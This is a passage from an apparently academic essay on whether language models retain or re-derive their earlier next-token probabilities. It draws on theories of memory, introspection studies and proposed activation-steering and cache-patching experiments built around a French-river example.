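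They also tried feeding forward the distribution alone, with no extra weight for the sampled token. This lowered average accuracy by 6 to 12 points for three of the four models. The results suggest that models can make some use of the blend as long as the sampled token dominates it. They did not test whether a model could use the blend to report a probability.

Another method, Coconut, replaces written tokens for part of the model's reasoning by feeding the model's hidden state directly back in as the next input. Zhuang and colleagues found that their own models could not use hidden states as input without retraining.

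Suppose the software deletes a cache made with Mixture of Inputs and rebuilds it from the text. If "Rhône" was the first token of the reply, the entry just before it is unchanged. But at "Rhône", the software looks up the plain vector for that token, so the contributions of "Loire" and "Seine" are lost. Later positions attend to this one, so their entries change too.

The software can recover the lost information by replaying the original procedure. It runs the network on the request, computes the distribution over rivers, and takes "Rhône" from the saved text instead of drawing a token. It then calculates the weights with the original settings, feeds the blend to the next position, and continues to the end of the reply. It has to go one token at a time because each input depends on the distribution before it. The result matches the original cache apart from rounding. A method that added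 random noise to the blend would also need a record of the noise. The cache is therefore merely an optimisation only if the software can repeat everything that shaped it, and the text alone may not be enough for that.

### Whether a regenerated trace counts as memory

If a model correctly answers "about ten percent" by reading a rebuilt trace, it isn't obvious that it has remembered anything. In "Remembering" (1966), the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed an influential test, now known as the causal theory of memory. Sutton and Windhorst (2009) quote its three conditions in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*. A person remembers something only if they represent it with reasonable accuracy, they experienced it, and that experience helped produce the state that now leads them to represent it.

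Michaelian and Robins (2018) show in *Beyond the Causal Theory?* why the third condition is needed. Roger goes to a magic show, then loses all memory of it in an accident. Later he makes up a story that happens to match the show in every detail. The story is accurate and Roger was there, but he isn't remembering, because his experience of the show played no part in producing the story.

The theory is about people and their experiences. To apply it to a language model, we can replace the experience with the original computation, leaving open whether the model experiences anything. A report based on a trace in the original cache can then meet all three conditions, since the original prediction left the trace and the trace led to the report. The cache can serve as memory even if a rebuilt one would have given the same answer, because Martin and Deutscher allow that a cause can be "operative"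 even if something else would have produced the same result without it.

A rebuilt trace fails the third condition, which requires a causal link to the original event. The network computed the trace in the morning from the user's request and the weights. The evening's computation contributed nothing to it, not even the word "Rhône", which comes after the predicting position. (For later tokens in a reply, the original run at least supplied the words before them.) The old and new traces match because they have the same causes, and neither caused the other. Shared causes make the match far more reliable than Roger's lucky story, but they don't provide the causal link that the condition requires.

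By the same standard, it doesn't matter where a trace is stored. Martin and Deutscher imagine creatures that can remember only while connected to a metal box, and they count this as remembering. The causal chain would be intact if the software had copied the evening's cache to a disk and loaded it in the morning, or if it had saved the residual stream vectors and recomputed the keys and values from those. Qasim and colleagues found that this recomputation gives exactly the same keys and values in layers with full attention.

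But a causal link is not always enough for remembering. In another of Martin and Deutscher's examples, Kent tells Gray about an accident he was in, loses his memory of it, and later hears the story back from Gray. Kent's experience helped cause his new account, but he has relearned the story and doesn't remember the accident. A model would be in the same position if an engineer logged its probability for "Rhône" and pasted it into the conversation the next morning.

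In a third example, a student writes chemical formulas on his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch during an exam. Martin and Deutscher say that he remembers what he wrote, but not what he read in the book. A model that writes "the Loire was more likely" in its reply and later repeats it from the text is in a similar position.

The theory also allows for partial memory. Deutscher (2017), in *Memory*, describes the view that people remember an event only to the extent that they retain a structural analogue of it, meaning something with a matching structure, and imagine or infer the rest. If a trace preserved the order of the three rivers but not their probabilities, a model that answered "third, with about ten percent" would be remembering the rank and inferring the number. Michaelian and Robins drop the requirement of a structural analogue because few philosophers now accept the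 account of mental representation behind it, but they still require the trace to represent the event.

Some philosophers reject the causal condition. Michaelian and Robins describe how memory science has moved from treating remembering as storage and retrieval to treating it as construction, and how some recent theories omit the causal condition as a result. A rebuilt trace might count as memory under such a theory. But the causal link still matters to anyone who wants to know what happened in the original run. If steering or deleted reasoning changed the prediction that evening, the original trace may reflect the change, but a trace rebuilt from the remaining text will not. The rebuilt trace would be the same even if a person had typed "Rhône" and the model had made no prediction that evening.

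## How a model could work the distribution out again, and how well this works

A model can answer the question about "Rhône" without remembering or recomputing its earlier prediction. To recompute "about ten percent" from the request for a French river, the model has to find the text before the word, ignore the text after it, predict the next token, and put the probability of "Rhône" into words.

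### From the request to a number

A model can easily find the right position in a two-line conversation, but a longer reply might mention the Rhône four times. The name's probability could be 0.10 at the first mention and 0.95 at a later one, where the preceding words left few alternatives. The vocabulary may also split the name into several tokens. If "Rh" had a probability of 0.10 and "ône" then had a probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole name would be their product, 0.099. A model that used only the second token would report 0.99.

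Next, the model has to leave out everything from "Rhône" onward. Later words cannot affect the cache entries for the request, but they can affect the report position, which can attend to "Rhône" and the user's question as easily as to the request. The model needs both the word and the question to work out which token the user means, so it has to use "Rhône" to identify the prediction and then keep the word from influencing the probabilities it recomputes.

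A model that predicts a probability perfectly may still state it inaccurately. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a test of this last step, in which a model turns a number into a word such as "unlikely" and later turns that word back into a number. The result can differ from the original because the two conversions disagree, or because the model uses only a few distinct values. For example, a model that rounds to the nearest ten percent will report both 0.06 and 0.14 as "ten percent".

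### What hindsight does to the estimate

Hindsight can distort an estimate even when the model reasons well. Suppose an imprecise re-derivation shows that the probability of "Rhône" was either 0.10 or 0.40, with both values equally likely. The best estimate is then 0.25. But the draw produced "Rhône", which is four times as likely under the higher value. By Bayes' rule, the higher value gets a weight of 0.8, and the estimate rises to 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.34.

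Updating on the sampled token makes estimates more accurate on average, because the token is evidence about an uncertain distribution. In this case, though, it moves the estimate further from the true value of 0.10. If the model could recompute the distribution perfectly, the token would add no information about it, and updating could only make the estimate worse.

The user's question can have the opposite effect and lower the model's estimate. People tend to ask about words that struck them as odd, so the question suggests that "Rhône" was unlikely. A model that used both clues might still give an estimate near 0.10, but only because two errors cancelled out.

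### The same weights in a different context

The model still has the weights that produced the original distribution, but at the report position they process a different input. The last layer's output there has to rank possible first tokens of an answer, such as "About" or "10", rather than rivers, as it did at the predicting position. The distribution over rivers can therefore appear only before the last layer, early enough for later layers to pick out the probability of "Rhône" and convert it into an answer.

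In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) speculate that a model might do this by what they call self-simulation. In their example, the user asks what the second character of the model's response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". The middle layers would first arrive at "Fuji", and later layers would extract the "u". The river question is harder, since the middle layers would have to supply both the name of the most likely answer and a probability for the third most likely.

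A model normally uses all its layers to make a prediction, as Riccio and Maturo's measurements showed. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) used the logit lens on the older models GPT-2 and RoBERTa and found that the probabilities of known next words changed sharply between the second-to-last layer and the last. A model that recomputes a probability in one pass would have to make such late adjustments earlier or do without them. It could spread the work over several positions, such as the words of the user's question, but it would still have the same number of layers.

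The question can also change how the network processes the text the question is about. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave Qwen3-32B ethical dilemmas with two options. One prompt asked for an immediate choice, and another asked the model to predict what it would choose after reasoning. In layer 60, attention from the last token was more spread out under the second prompt. Copying that attention pattern into the run with the first prompt accounted for 23.9 percent of the difference between the two predictions. The change was useful there because the model was supposed to anticipate the result of longer reasoning, but in the river case any such change would be an error.

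Written reasoning makes up for the shortage of layers. The model could write "I would probably say the Loire, then the Seine" before giving a number. But each word is only one draw, which gives little information about a probability of 0.10. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.03 takes 100 independent draws, since √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) = 0.03. Draws within one reply aren't independent, because the model can read the earlier ones, and a list of rivers would normally name the Loire once instead of 55 times.

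### Whether re-derivation counts as privileged access

Researchers disagree about whether a report has to draw on something unavailable to outsiders to count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan deliberately don't require this. They call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They follow philosophers who think people learn about their own minds largely as they learn about other people's, for instance by simulating what someone would do.

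Re-derivation resembles that kind of simulation, but whether it meets the causal condition depends on what the report is about. Like a rebuilt trace, a re-derived distribution has no causal link to the original one, though it is causally linked to the model's lasting mechanism. A report based on it could therefore count as introspection about how the model tends to answer.

Song and colleagues object that this definition misses the practical point of introspection. If an outsider could do equally well by the same method, asking the model about itself is no better than using an external evaluator. They therefore proposed the stricter test, which compares the model with outsiders who use no more computation.

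A re-derived river report would fail that test against an outsider who has the weights. But most users don't have them, and the model might well outperform those users. The test covers only outsiders "without special knowledge of the situation", and it isn't clear whether having a copy of the weights counts as special knowledge.

### Testing prompted judgements against measured probabilities

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models use their own word probabilities when they answer questions about words. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and gave none of them extra training. The experiment closest to the river question used four sets of 1,000 text openings, each with two candidate next words. The researchers measured a model's preference between the words directly, from its probabilities:

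direct = log P(word 1) − log P(word 2)

They also asked the model which word was the better continuation, with the options numbered 1 and 2:

prompted = log P(number of word 1) − log P(number of word 2), averaged over both orders of the options

For "Loire" and "Rhône", the direct score is log(0.55 ÷ 0.10), or 1.70. Suppose the model, when asked, gives the Loire's number a probability of 0.8 and the Rhône's 0.2, a difference in log probability of 1.39. With the options swapped, it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, a difference of 0.41. The prompted score is the average, 0.90. If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its prompted scores should rise and fall with its direct scores from one text to the next.

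Some agreement would appear anyway, since all these models have learned the same language. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model's prompted scores with every other model's direct scores as well as its own. The models included near-twins, versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. If a model has privileged access, its prompted scores should match its own direct scores better than a near-twin's.

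The experiment found no such advantage. After the researchers adjusted for how similar two models' direct scores were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's, on any of the four sets of text. A similar experiment with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences gave the same result. On the pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's own two scores never exceeded 0.25, so one score accounted for at most about 6 percent of the variation in the other. The models could do the task, since they usually picked the grammatical sentence.

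The wording of the prompts limits the conclusion. The prompts asked which word or sentence was better, and a model can answer that from its knowledge of English. The results show that these models don't consult their own probabilities by default, but a direct question about those probabilities might have produced different answers. The near-twins also make the test very hard to pass, because if two models have almost the same probabilities, even a perfect report on one will describe the other nearly as well.

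### Predicting oneself better than another model can

Training can make models better at predicting their own behavior. Binder and colleagues trained models on 30,000 questions about what they would do in a hypothetical situation, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even. The models had to answer without written reasoning, and the researchers checked each answer by giving the model the situation itself in a separate conversation. Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always gave the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

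The researchers then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour, using the same number of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, but GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it, by 49.4 percent to 36.6 percent. More examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

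They also measured how well models predict their whole distribution of answers. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. When asked for the second letter of its answer, it should say "a" 70 percent of the time. Training reduced Llama's average error on such questions from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, had an error of 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, with no information about how likely the others were.

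This is the best evidence here that a model can work out a whole distribution again, not just its most likely answer. But Llama expressed the probabilities only through how often it gave each letter, so the experiment did not test whether it could turn a prediction into a stated number such as "70 percent".

The ability was also narrow. Trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when the question concerned a long reply, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Self-simulation would explain this, because a network can't generate an entire story in one pass. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5 percent of the time.

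Song and colleagues question whether even the successful cases show privileged access, because Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were. Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so each may learn its own behavior more easily without privileged access.

Naphade and colleagues found a smaller advantage in models without special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks that models must do without written reasoning. In one, a model predicts a given word of its own reply, from the first to the tenth. Scores on this task ranged from 38 to 60 percent. Across the benchmark, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This comparison doesn't control for similarity between models either. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

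### Why a self-prediction advantage does not show retention

Even if the advantage is real, it doesn't show that a model keeps a record of its earlier predictions. In the tests by Binder and colleagues, the correct answers came from separate conversations, which left no trace in the cache of the conversation where the model answered. The models could have done better than outsiders by using their own weights to re-derive the answers.

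A model that read a retained trace would also have an advantage over the outsider. If recomputing and reading a trace each made an advantage 90 percent likely, observing an advantage would leave the odds between the two explanations unchanged. Replacing the outsider with an exact copy of the model wouldn't help tell them apart, since the copy could recompute the prediction or read a rebuilt trace just as well.

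Recomputing and remembering are also hard to separate in these experiments. When the model processes a quoted prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount", it predicts the next token at the end of the quotation, before it reaches the question about the second character. Self-simulation might start by reading that prediction from the cache instead of computing one at the report position. The model would then be using a trace from the current run rather than from the run it is supposed to describe.

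The missing advantage in the word-prediction experiment is more informative, because those prompts contained the opening of each text. The models could therefore have re-derived their preferences or read them from the cache, and either would have made their answers match their own probabilities more closely. The null result counts against both, at least for untrained models that have to judge which word is better.

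### Whether the text alone could explain the reports

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise the more basic objection that a model may appear to report on its internal states when it is only responding to cues in the text. They re-examined an experiment in which models had learned one fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and then read evidence for a false alternative, such as Rome. Other researchers had measured how strongly each answer was represented across the model's layers, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples.

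Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that saw only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. For Llama 3 70B, the classifier was right 50 percent of the time about the true answer and 55 percent about the false one, compared with 46 and 54 percent for the model itself. The same problem applies to a report about "Rhône", because a classifier could learn from the words alone that common names are usually more probable than rare ones.

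In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues had models predict labels derived from the models' own activations as they processed sentences about right and wrong conduct. Llama-3.1-8B did well when the labels reflected whether the conduct was wrong. When the labels instead came from an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

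The classifier's success shows that the text is enough for the task, but a model could still be using its internal states. An arbitrary pattern in the activations may also be an unfair test, because it might never affect anything the model writes, whereas the network computes next-token probabilities at every position.

Cross-prediction provides another reply, because GPT-4o had the same questions and examples as Llama and still predicted Llama less well. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, but they think introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent its own states as states. They point out that judging whether a review is positive also uses internal states, and nobody calls that introspection. On this view, a model that recomputed its earlier probability of 0.10 exactly would have predicted a river a second time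 without monitoring its own states.

Experiments can also rule out the text as an explanation by changing a model's activations while keeping the words the same. When Rubin and colleagues did this to one of nine sentences, a fully trained base model identified the disturbed sentence 89.6 percent of the time. But a simple classifier could locate the disturbance well above chance even in a network with random weights, so this information may be much easier to read than a probability.

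Models may also notice that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Singh and colleagues told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, but on some trials they instead added text saying the model was obsessed with a topic. Llama-3.1-70B often reported an injected thought even on those trials. When it could choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no change, it performed near chance. A model asked about "Rhône" could make a similar mistake and call the word unlikely because the question is unusual.

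## How an experiment can separate re-derivation from retained traces

In an ordinary conversation, a retained trace and a re-derivation lead to the same report for every word, because both depend only on the text and the weights. Asking about more words therefore can't separate them. An experiment has to change the stored state so that it no longer matches the text, then check which of the two the report matches.

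The experiment needs to replace the trace with a false one that would lead to a different probability. Deleting the trace isn't enough, because a model that normally reads it might re-derive the probability once the trace is gone, and its report would stay the same.

### Tools for reading and changing the stored state

In probing, researchers train a simple classifier or regression to recover a quantity from a network's activations or cache entries. A probe might recover the probability of "Rhône" from the cache entry at the predicting position. The network computes the probability there, so this result would be unsurprising, and it wouldn't show that later positions use the information. Asvin G. and Lindsey could easily decode the entropy of the upcoming distribution from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but steering along the directions used for decoding barely changed the entropy.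 Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used a probe to tell altered runs from unaltered ones in models whose own answers were no better than chance. Probes are still useful for deciding which positions and layers to alter.

Patching replaces activations or cache entries with ones from another run to test whether the stored information affects the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction matters. Copying an entry from a working run into a damaged one tests whether that entry is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the entry is necessary for it.

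Damaging a trace and restoring it can give conflicting results. If the model can also re-derive the probabilities, damaging the trace will do little. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where backup components compensated for about 70 percent of a lost contribution. At that rate, removing a trace that the model fully relied on would show only about 30 percent of its effect. Restoring a trace can also fail to reveal its role, because the model's report may need both a trace of the candidates and a record of which one the software drew. In that case, restoring only one of them will do nothing.

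Mean ablation replaces an entry with its average over many other runs, which removes whatever was specific to this one. Kumaran and colleagues averaged over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence answers. If ablating the predicting position made the river report worse, the model must have used something stored there, but that could have been information about the request rather than the prediction. The choice of replacement also matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that conclusions can change with how a run is corrupted and how the outcome is measured.

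Attention blocking sets the attention from one position to another to zero. It tests whether information travels by a particular route, such as directly from the predicting position to the report position. It doesn't show what the information is, and the information may also reach the report position through positions in between.

Steering can create a false trace by adding a chosen vector at a chosen position, but the vector might change the report by some other path. For example, a vector that makes "Rhône" more likely might also strengthen the model's associations with the river, and the model might report a high number because of those associations, without reading any probability. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes this problem and recommends interventions that could produce an accurate report only through the state being reported.

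### A false trace for "Rhône"

The following experiment is a proposal. Researchers have carried out parts of it, but not with reported next-token probabilities.

The model processes the request for a French river. The researchers add a vector in a middle layer, only at the predicting position, scaled so that the probability of "Rhône" rises from 0.10 to 0.55. They then remove the steering and supply "Rhône" as the next token, regardless of which token would have been sampled. The user's question follows, and the model must answer immediately with a number. In a second run, they repeat everything without the steering. Both runs contain the same text.

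Raising the probability from 0.10 to 0.55 changes the odds from 1:9 to 11:9, a factor of 11. This corresponds to an increase of 2.40 in the logit of "Rhône", since the natural logarithm of 11 is 2.40. If the other logits stay the same, the other probabilities are halved:

| Next token | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Loire | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| Seine | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Rhône | 0.10 | 0.55 |
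| everything else | 0.05 | 0.025 |

A model that reads a retained trace should report a probability near 0.55 for "Rhône" in the steered run. A model that re-derives the probability from the request should report about 0.10, and a guess based on the text shouldn't change.

The other rivers provide a test for bypassing. If the user asks about "Seine" instead, a model that reads the trace should report 0.15, half the usual value, even though the vector was unrelated to the Seine. If the model merely had stronger associations with the Rhône, there would be no reason to expect that drop. The researchers should also steer the model to make "Rhône" less likely. If the reported probability rises in both cases, the report is responding to the disturbance rather than to the probability.

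Real reports will often fall somewhere between the predictions. One way to measure how closely they follow the steering is to compare log odds, where the log odds of a probability p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)):

share = (log odds of steered report − log odds of unsteered report) ÷ 2.40

A report that rises from 0.12 to 0.30 has a share of 0.48. But the average can combine two different kinds of answer. If a model reports 0.55 in 40 percent of runs and 0.10 in the rest, its average is 0.28, even though it never reports a number in between.

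Even a model that relies entirely on traces might not reach a share of 1, because of the depth limit. In the six-layer model, a vector added after layer 5 would change only the cache entries of layer 6. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the experiment at several steering depths before concluding that no usable trace exists.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, used a similar manipulation but measured what the model wrote next instead of asking it for a probability. Qwen3-4B, asked for a whole number from 1 to 30, normally answered 17. When they changed the activity of one neuron at the last position before the answer, it answered 15. They removed the change before the model processed the first digit, which was 1 both times. The text was therefore identical when the model chose the second digit, and the change could influence that choice only through the cache.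 Swapping all the affected cache entries between the two runs also swapped the second digit. Replacing entries with copies of themselves changed nothing.

Huang and Liu chose this prompt because it was the only one where their measurements showed the answer switching. On it, 17 and 15 were nearly tied. Exchanging the entries of two layers moved the log odds of 7 against 5 by about 0.29 in either direction. This was enough to turn 15 back into 17 but not 17 into 15, because the run that produced 15 was much closer to the tie. The river experiment should therefore measure how far the reported number moves, as well as how often the model switches from "unlikely" to "likely".

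### How re-derivation could follow the steering too

The main difficulty is that re-derivation also reads the request from the cache. If the researchers steered every position of the request towards "Rhône", a fresh prediction from those entries might also give 0.55. The model's report would then follow the stored state even though the model never used a trace of its earlier prediction.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a spectrum from recomputing what the model would have said, using only the raw input, to retrieving its earlier intention. A model can also use any representation in between. That paper's experiment steered all the tokens of a sentence, and *Latent Introspection* steered a whole exchange between user and model, so neither experiment can distinguish a change in the model's prediction from a change in how it read the text.

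Steering only the predicting position reduces the problem, because the entries for the request come earlier and can't be affected. In a chat, the position just before the reply usually holds a formatting marker with little content of its own, so re-derivation is less likely to depend on it. But the marker's entry might still contain a summary of the request, and steering could change that summary.

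The entries for the reply need separate treatment. "Rhône" comes after the predicting position and can attend to the steered entry, so its own entry may record that the word was expected. To find out which route the information takes, researchers can compute the reply's entries with or without the false trace, and then choose which version of the predicting position's entry is in the cache when the user's question begins. For "Rhône", the possible reports are:

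| Predicting position's entry during the question | Entry used to compute the reply | Trace read directly | Trace read through "Rhône" | Re-derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| steered | steered | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| steered | original | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| original | steered | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Asvin G. and Lindsey used a similar delay when they tested whether a model could tell that someone else had written the start of its answer. They replaced cache entries only after the answer was complete, which left the answer's entries untouched. But the replaced entries belonged to the user's prompt, and a model re-deriving its earlier probabilities would read those too.

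Blocking attention provides a further check. If no position from "Rhône" onward can attend to the predicting position, the false trace should have no effect. The researchers can also block the question and the report position from attending to the request, while leaving the predicting position available. A model that still reports about 0.55 is unlikely to be re-deriving the answer, since it can no longer access most of what it would need.

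Finally, the researchers should check that the steering has not changed how the model reads the request. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* did this by asking models to repeat the steered sentence word for word. If the river model repeats the request as "Name the river that runs through Lyon", the steering has changed more than the prediction. A correct repetition is weaker evidence that the reading is unchanged, because the model might copy the words from entries in lower layers while re-derivation uses altered entries in higher layers. The user could also restate the request in the question. Re-derivation could then use an undisturbed copy, which should bring its estimate back towards 0.10.

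### Controls

The software can also raise the probability of "Rhône" to 0.55 by adding 2.40 to its logit after the last layer. The word is then as likely to be drawn as in the steered run, but the cache doesn't change, so with the text held fixed the report shouldn't change either. Temperature also acts after the last layer, so if reports on the same text differ between temperatures by more than rounding could explain, the procedure has a mistake. If each temperature produces its own text, the reports may reflect the style of the text instead of the temperature, as Song and colleagues found.

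Another control is to delete the cache after the steered run and rebuild it from the text without steering. This removes the false trace, so the report should return to its unsteered value. If the reported value stays near 0.55, the steering is probably still on or has affected the text.

Random vectors test whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. This matters because models can apparently detect a disturbance without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) concluded this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* from models that detected an injected concept but often named the wrong one. Researchers usually give the random vector the same length as the real one. Ferrara objects that vectors of equal length may disrupt the model by very different amounts, and proposes matching the disruption instead. In the river example, steering moves the distribution by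 a KL divergence of 0.63 nats. A matched random vector should move it equally far but leave the probability of "Rhône" near 0.10, and a model that reads the trace should then report about 0.10.

Asking unrelated questions shows whether steering changes answers in general. In *Introspection or entropy?*, injecting a concept made models more inclined to say yes even when asked whether the Earth is flat. One model that Lederman and Mahowald steered said yes 16 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

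These questions have to be hard enough, because *Latent Introspection* found almost no change on simple factual questions but a shift of up to 26 percentage points on questions that models often get wrong. A suitable control for the river question would ask for an uncertain number, such as the chance of rain in Paris on a June day. A better one would ask about the probability of a word from an earlier reply, since the steering can't have affected the entries for that reply.

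A second model that reads the same text can show how much the words alone reveal. If the text is identical in the steered and unsteered runs, its estimates can't differ between them. But if the first model reasons in writing before it gives a number, a false trace might lead it to write "the Rhône was the obvious choice", and it could then base its number on those words. The second model's estimate would also rise in that case, which would show that the text had revealed the answer.

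Steering may also put the network into states that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this with a wide range of methods, and argues that it can be harmless or seriously misleading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them and produce the expected answer through them. In a pronoun task, two common measures of an altered activation's distance from natural ones were worse than chance at identifying these cases.

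Liu and Chen's test restricts the neurons in later layers to the ranges seen in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the effect disappears. It worked well for most of the planted pathways, but not reliably for those whose neurons all stayed within their normal ranges. They also found that interventions trained to produce a particular answer tended to work through the artificial routes. In the river experiment, researchers should therefore adjust the vector only until the next-token distribution is right, and never tune it to produce the desired report.

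If the report doesn't change, the model may not use the trace, or the experiment may be too weak to detect its use. Ferrara addressed this problem by training a model to report the interventions, and the trained model passed the same test almost perfectly. A river experiment could include a model trained to report steered probabilities. If that model succeeded where ordinary models failed, that would show that the entries contain enough information for a report and that the ordinary models were not using it.

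### Predictions for each source

A false trace can't distinguish re-derivation from a guess, because it should affect neither. To tell them apart, researchers could train the model to name the Rhône 55 percent of the time. Re-derivation uses the new weights and should give 0.55, while a guess from general knowledge about rivers should stay near 0.10. But the training might separately teach the model that it often names the Rhône, so it could pass this test too without re-deriving the probability.

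A stored evaluation should stay near certainty in all these cases, since the answer is correct either way. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence was affected by steering at the position just after an answer, but not at the position just before it. A test for a stored evaluation should therefore replace the entry at the position just after the answer with one from a run where the answer was wrong.

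The table gives the report each source should produce for "Rhône" if it works perfectly. In the row where the request changes, the cache entries for the request come from a request for the river that runs through Lyon, while the predicting position keeps its original entry.

| Manipulation | Retained trace | Re-derivation | Stored evaluation | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | near 1 | about 0.10 |
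| Steering at the predicting position only | 0.55 | 0.10 | near 1 | about 0.10 |
| Same steering, with attention to that position blocked from "Rhône" onward | not 0.55 | 0.10 | near 1 | about 0.10 |
| Same steering, with the cache then rebuilt from the text | 0.10 | 0.10 | near 1 | about 0.10 |
| Logit of "Rhône" raised after the last layer | 0.10 | 0.10 | near 1 | about 0.10 |
| Entries for the request replaced after the reply | 0.10 | much higher | near 1 | much higher |
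| Entry just after the answer replaced with one from a wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | low | about 0.10 |
| Weights trained to name the Rhône 55 percent of the time | 0.55 | 0.55 | near 1 | about 0.10 |

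## Traces of surprise and uncertainty after a token is read

If the network compared "Rhône" with its earlier prediction as soon as it read the word, it could store how surprising the word was for the report position to read later. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for such a quantity in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. The instruct version is the base version, trained only to predict text, after further training (post-training) to make it a chat assistant.

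### Sorting activations by surprisal and entropy

Asvin G. and Lindsey recorded the residual stream at many positions and used the model's output probabilities to label each recording with several quantities. At the position of "Rhône", the surprisal of the incoming token is 2.30 nats, and the entropy of the distribution it came from is 1.07 nats. At the next position, the same 2.30 nats is labelled as the surprisal of the previous token. They included that quantity to test whether the information is still in the residual stream one step later.

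For each quantity, they sorted the recordings by value, split them into 20 or 40 groups, and averaged the vectors in each group. In layer 21, the averages for each quantity formed a curve ordered from the lowest values to the highest. So the activations after a token vary systematically with how surprising the token was and how uncertain the prediction before it was.

A smooth curve of averages doesn't show how precisely a single vector reveals a token's surprisal, because averaging removes the variation within each group. The groups also differ in other ways. Low-surprisal tokens include many common words and the second halves of split words, so the curve may partly reflect what kind of token the model has just read.

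The next table compares the base model's averages on web text with the instruct model's, first on the same web text and then on the instruct model's own chat replies. "Direction" is the average cosine similarity between groups with the same value, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. "Shape" is centered kernel alignment, which ignores rotation and is 1 if the averages have the same arrangement relative to each other.

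| Quantity | Direction, web text | Direction, own replies | Shape, own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the incoming token | 0.33 to 0.74 | −0.38 to −0.06 | at least 0.79 |
| Surprisal of the token before it | 0.33 to 0.74 | −0.38 to −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Entropy of the distribution the incoming token came from | 0.07 | −0.38 to −0.06 | 0.16 |

(The ranges cover several quantities at once. The paper's main text gives lower shape scores, 0.2 to 0.5, which seem to describe all 80 layers and not only layer 21.)

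Post-training left the surprisal directions fairly similar on web text but changed them completely on the model's own replies. Chat formatting doesn't explain the change. Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the instruct model and the format fixed but swapped in replies from a small Qwen model, and the directions for those replies were still nearly unrelated to the directions for the model's own. A component that had learned to read surprisal from web text would therefore probably misread it in the model's own replies, which are what users ask about.

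Of these quantities, only the entropy of the earlier distribution describes the prediction as a whole, and its representation was the least stable. The representation changed even when both versions were given the same web text. The model may still represent entropy in another form after post-training, but there is little sign of a fixed format that later layers could use.

The surprisal of the previous token also changed shape on the model's own replies. The information isn't necessarily lost after one step, because later positions can still read the cache entries at "Rhône" directly.

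### How a surprising word changes the next prediction

Asvin G. and Lindsey wanted to explain why chat models are more certain when they continue their own text. They gave five instruct models of different families the same 20 prompts, then had each model read the replies of all five. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own replies. The reduction was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion. OLMo 3 32B has published versions from each stage of training. Its base model did not show the reduction, which appeared with the first stage of post-training.

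The models processed these replies as finished text, so they had no stored state from the original runs. A model that treats its own text differently must therefore be using something it can compute while reading.

Surprisal is a plausible candidate. A model's own replies mostly contain tokens to which it assigns high probability, and a run of these low-surprisal tokens might make it more confident about the next one. Even the base model's entropy fell as the text grew when it generated at a low temperature, whereas it stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1. But low-temperature text also tends to be repetitive, which would make it easier to predict anyway.

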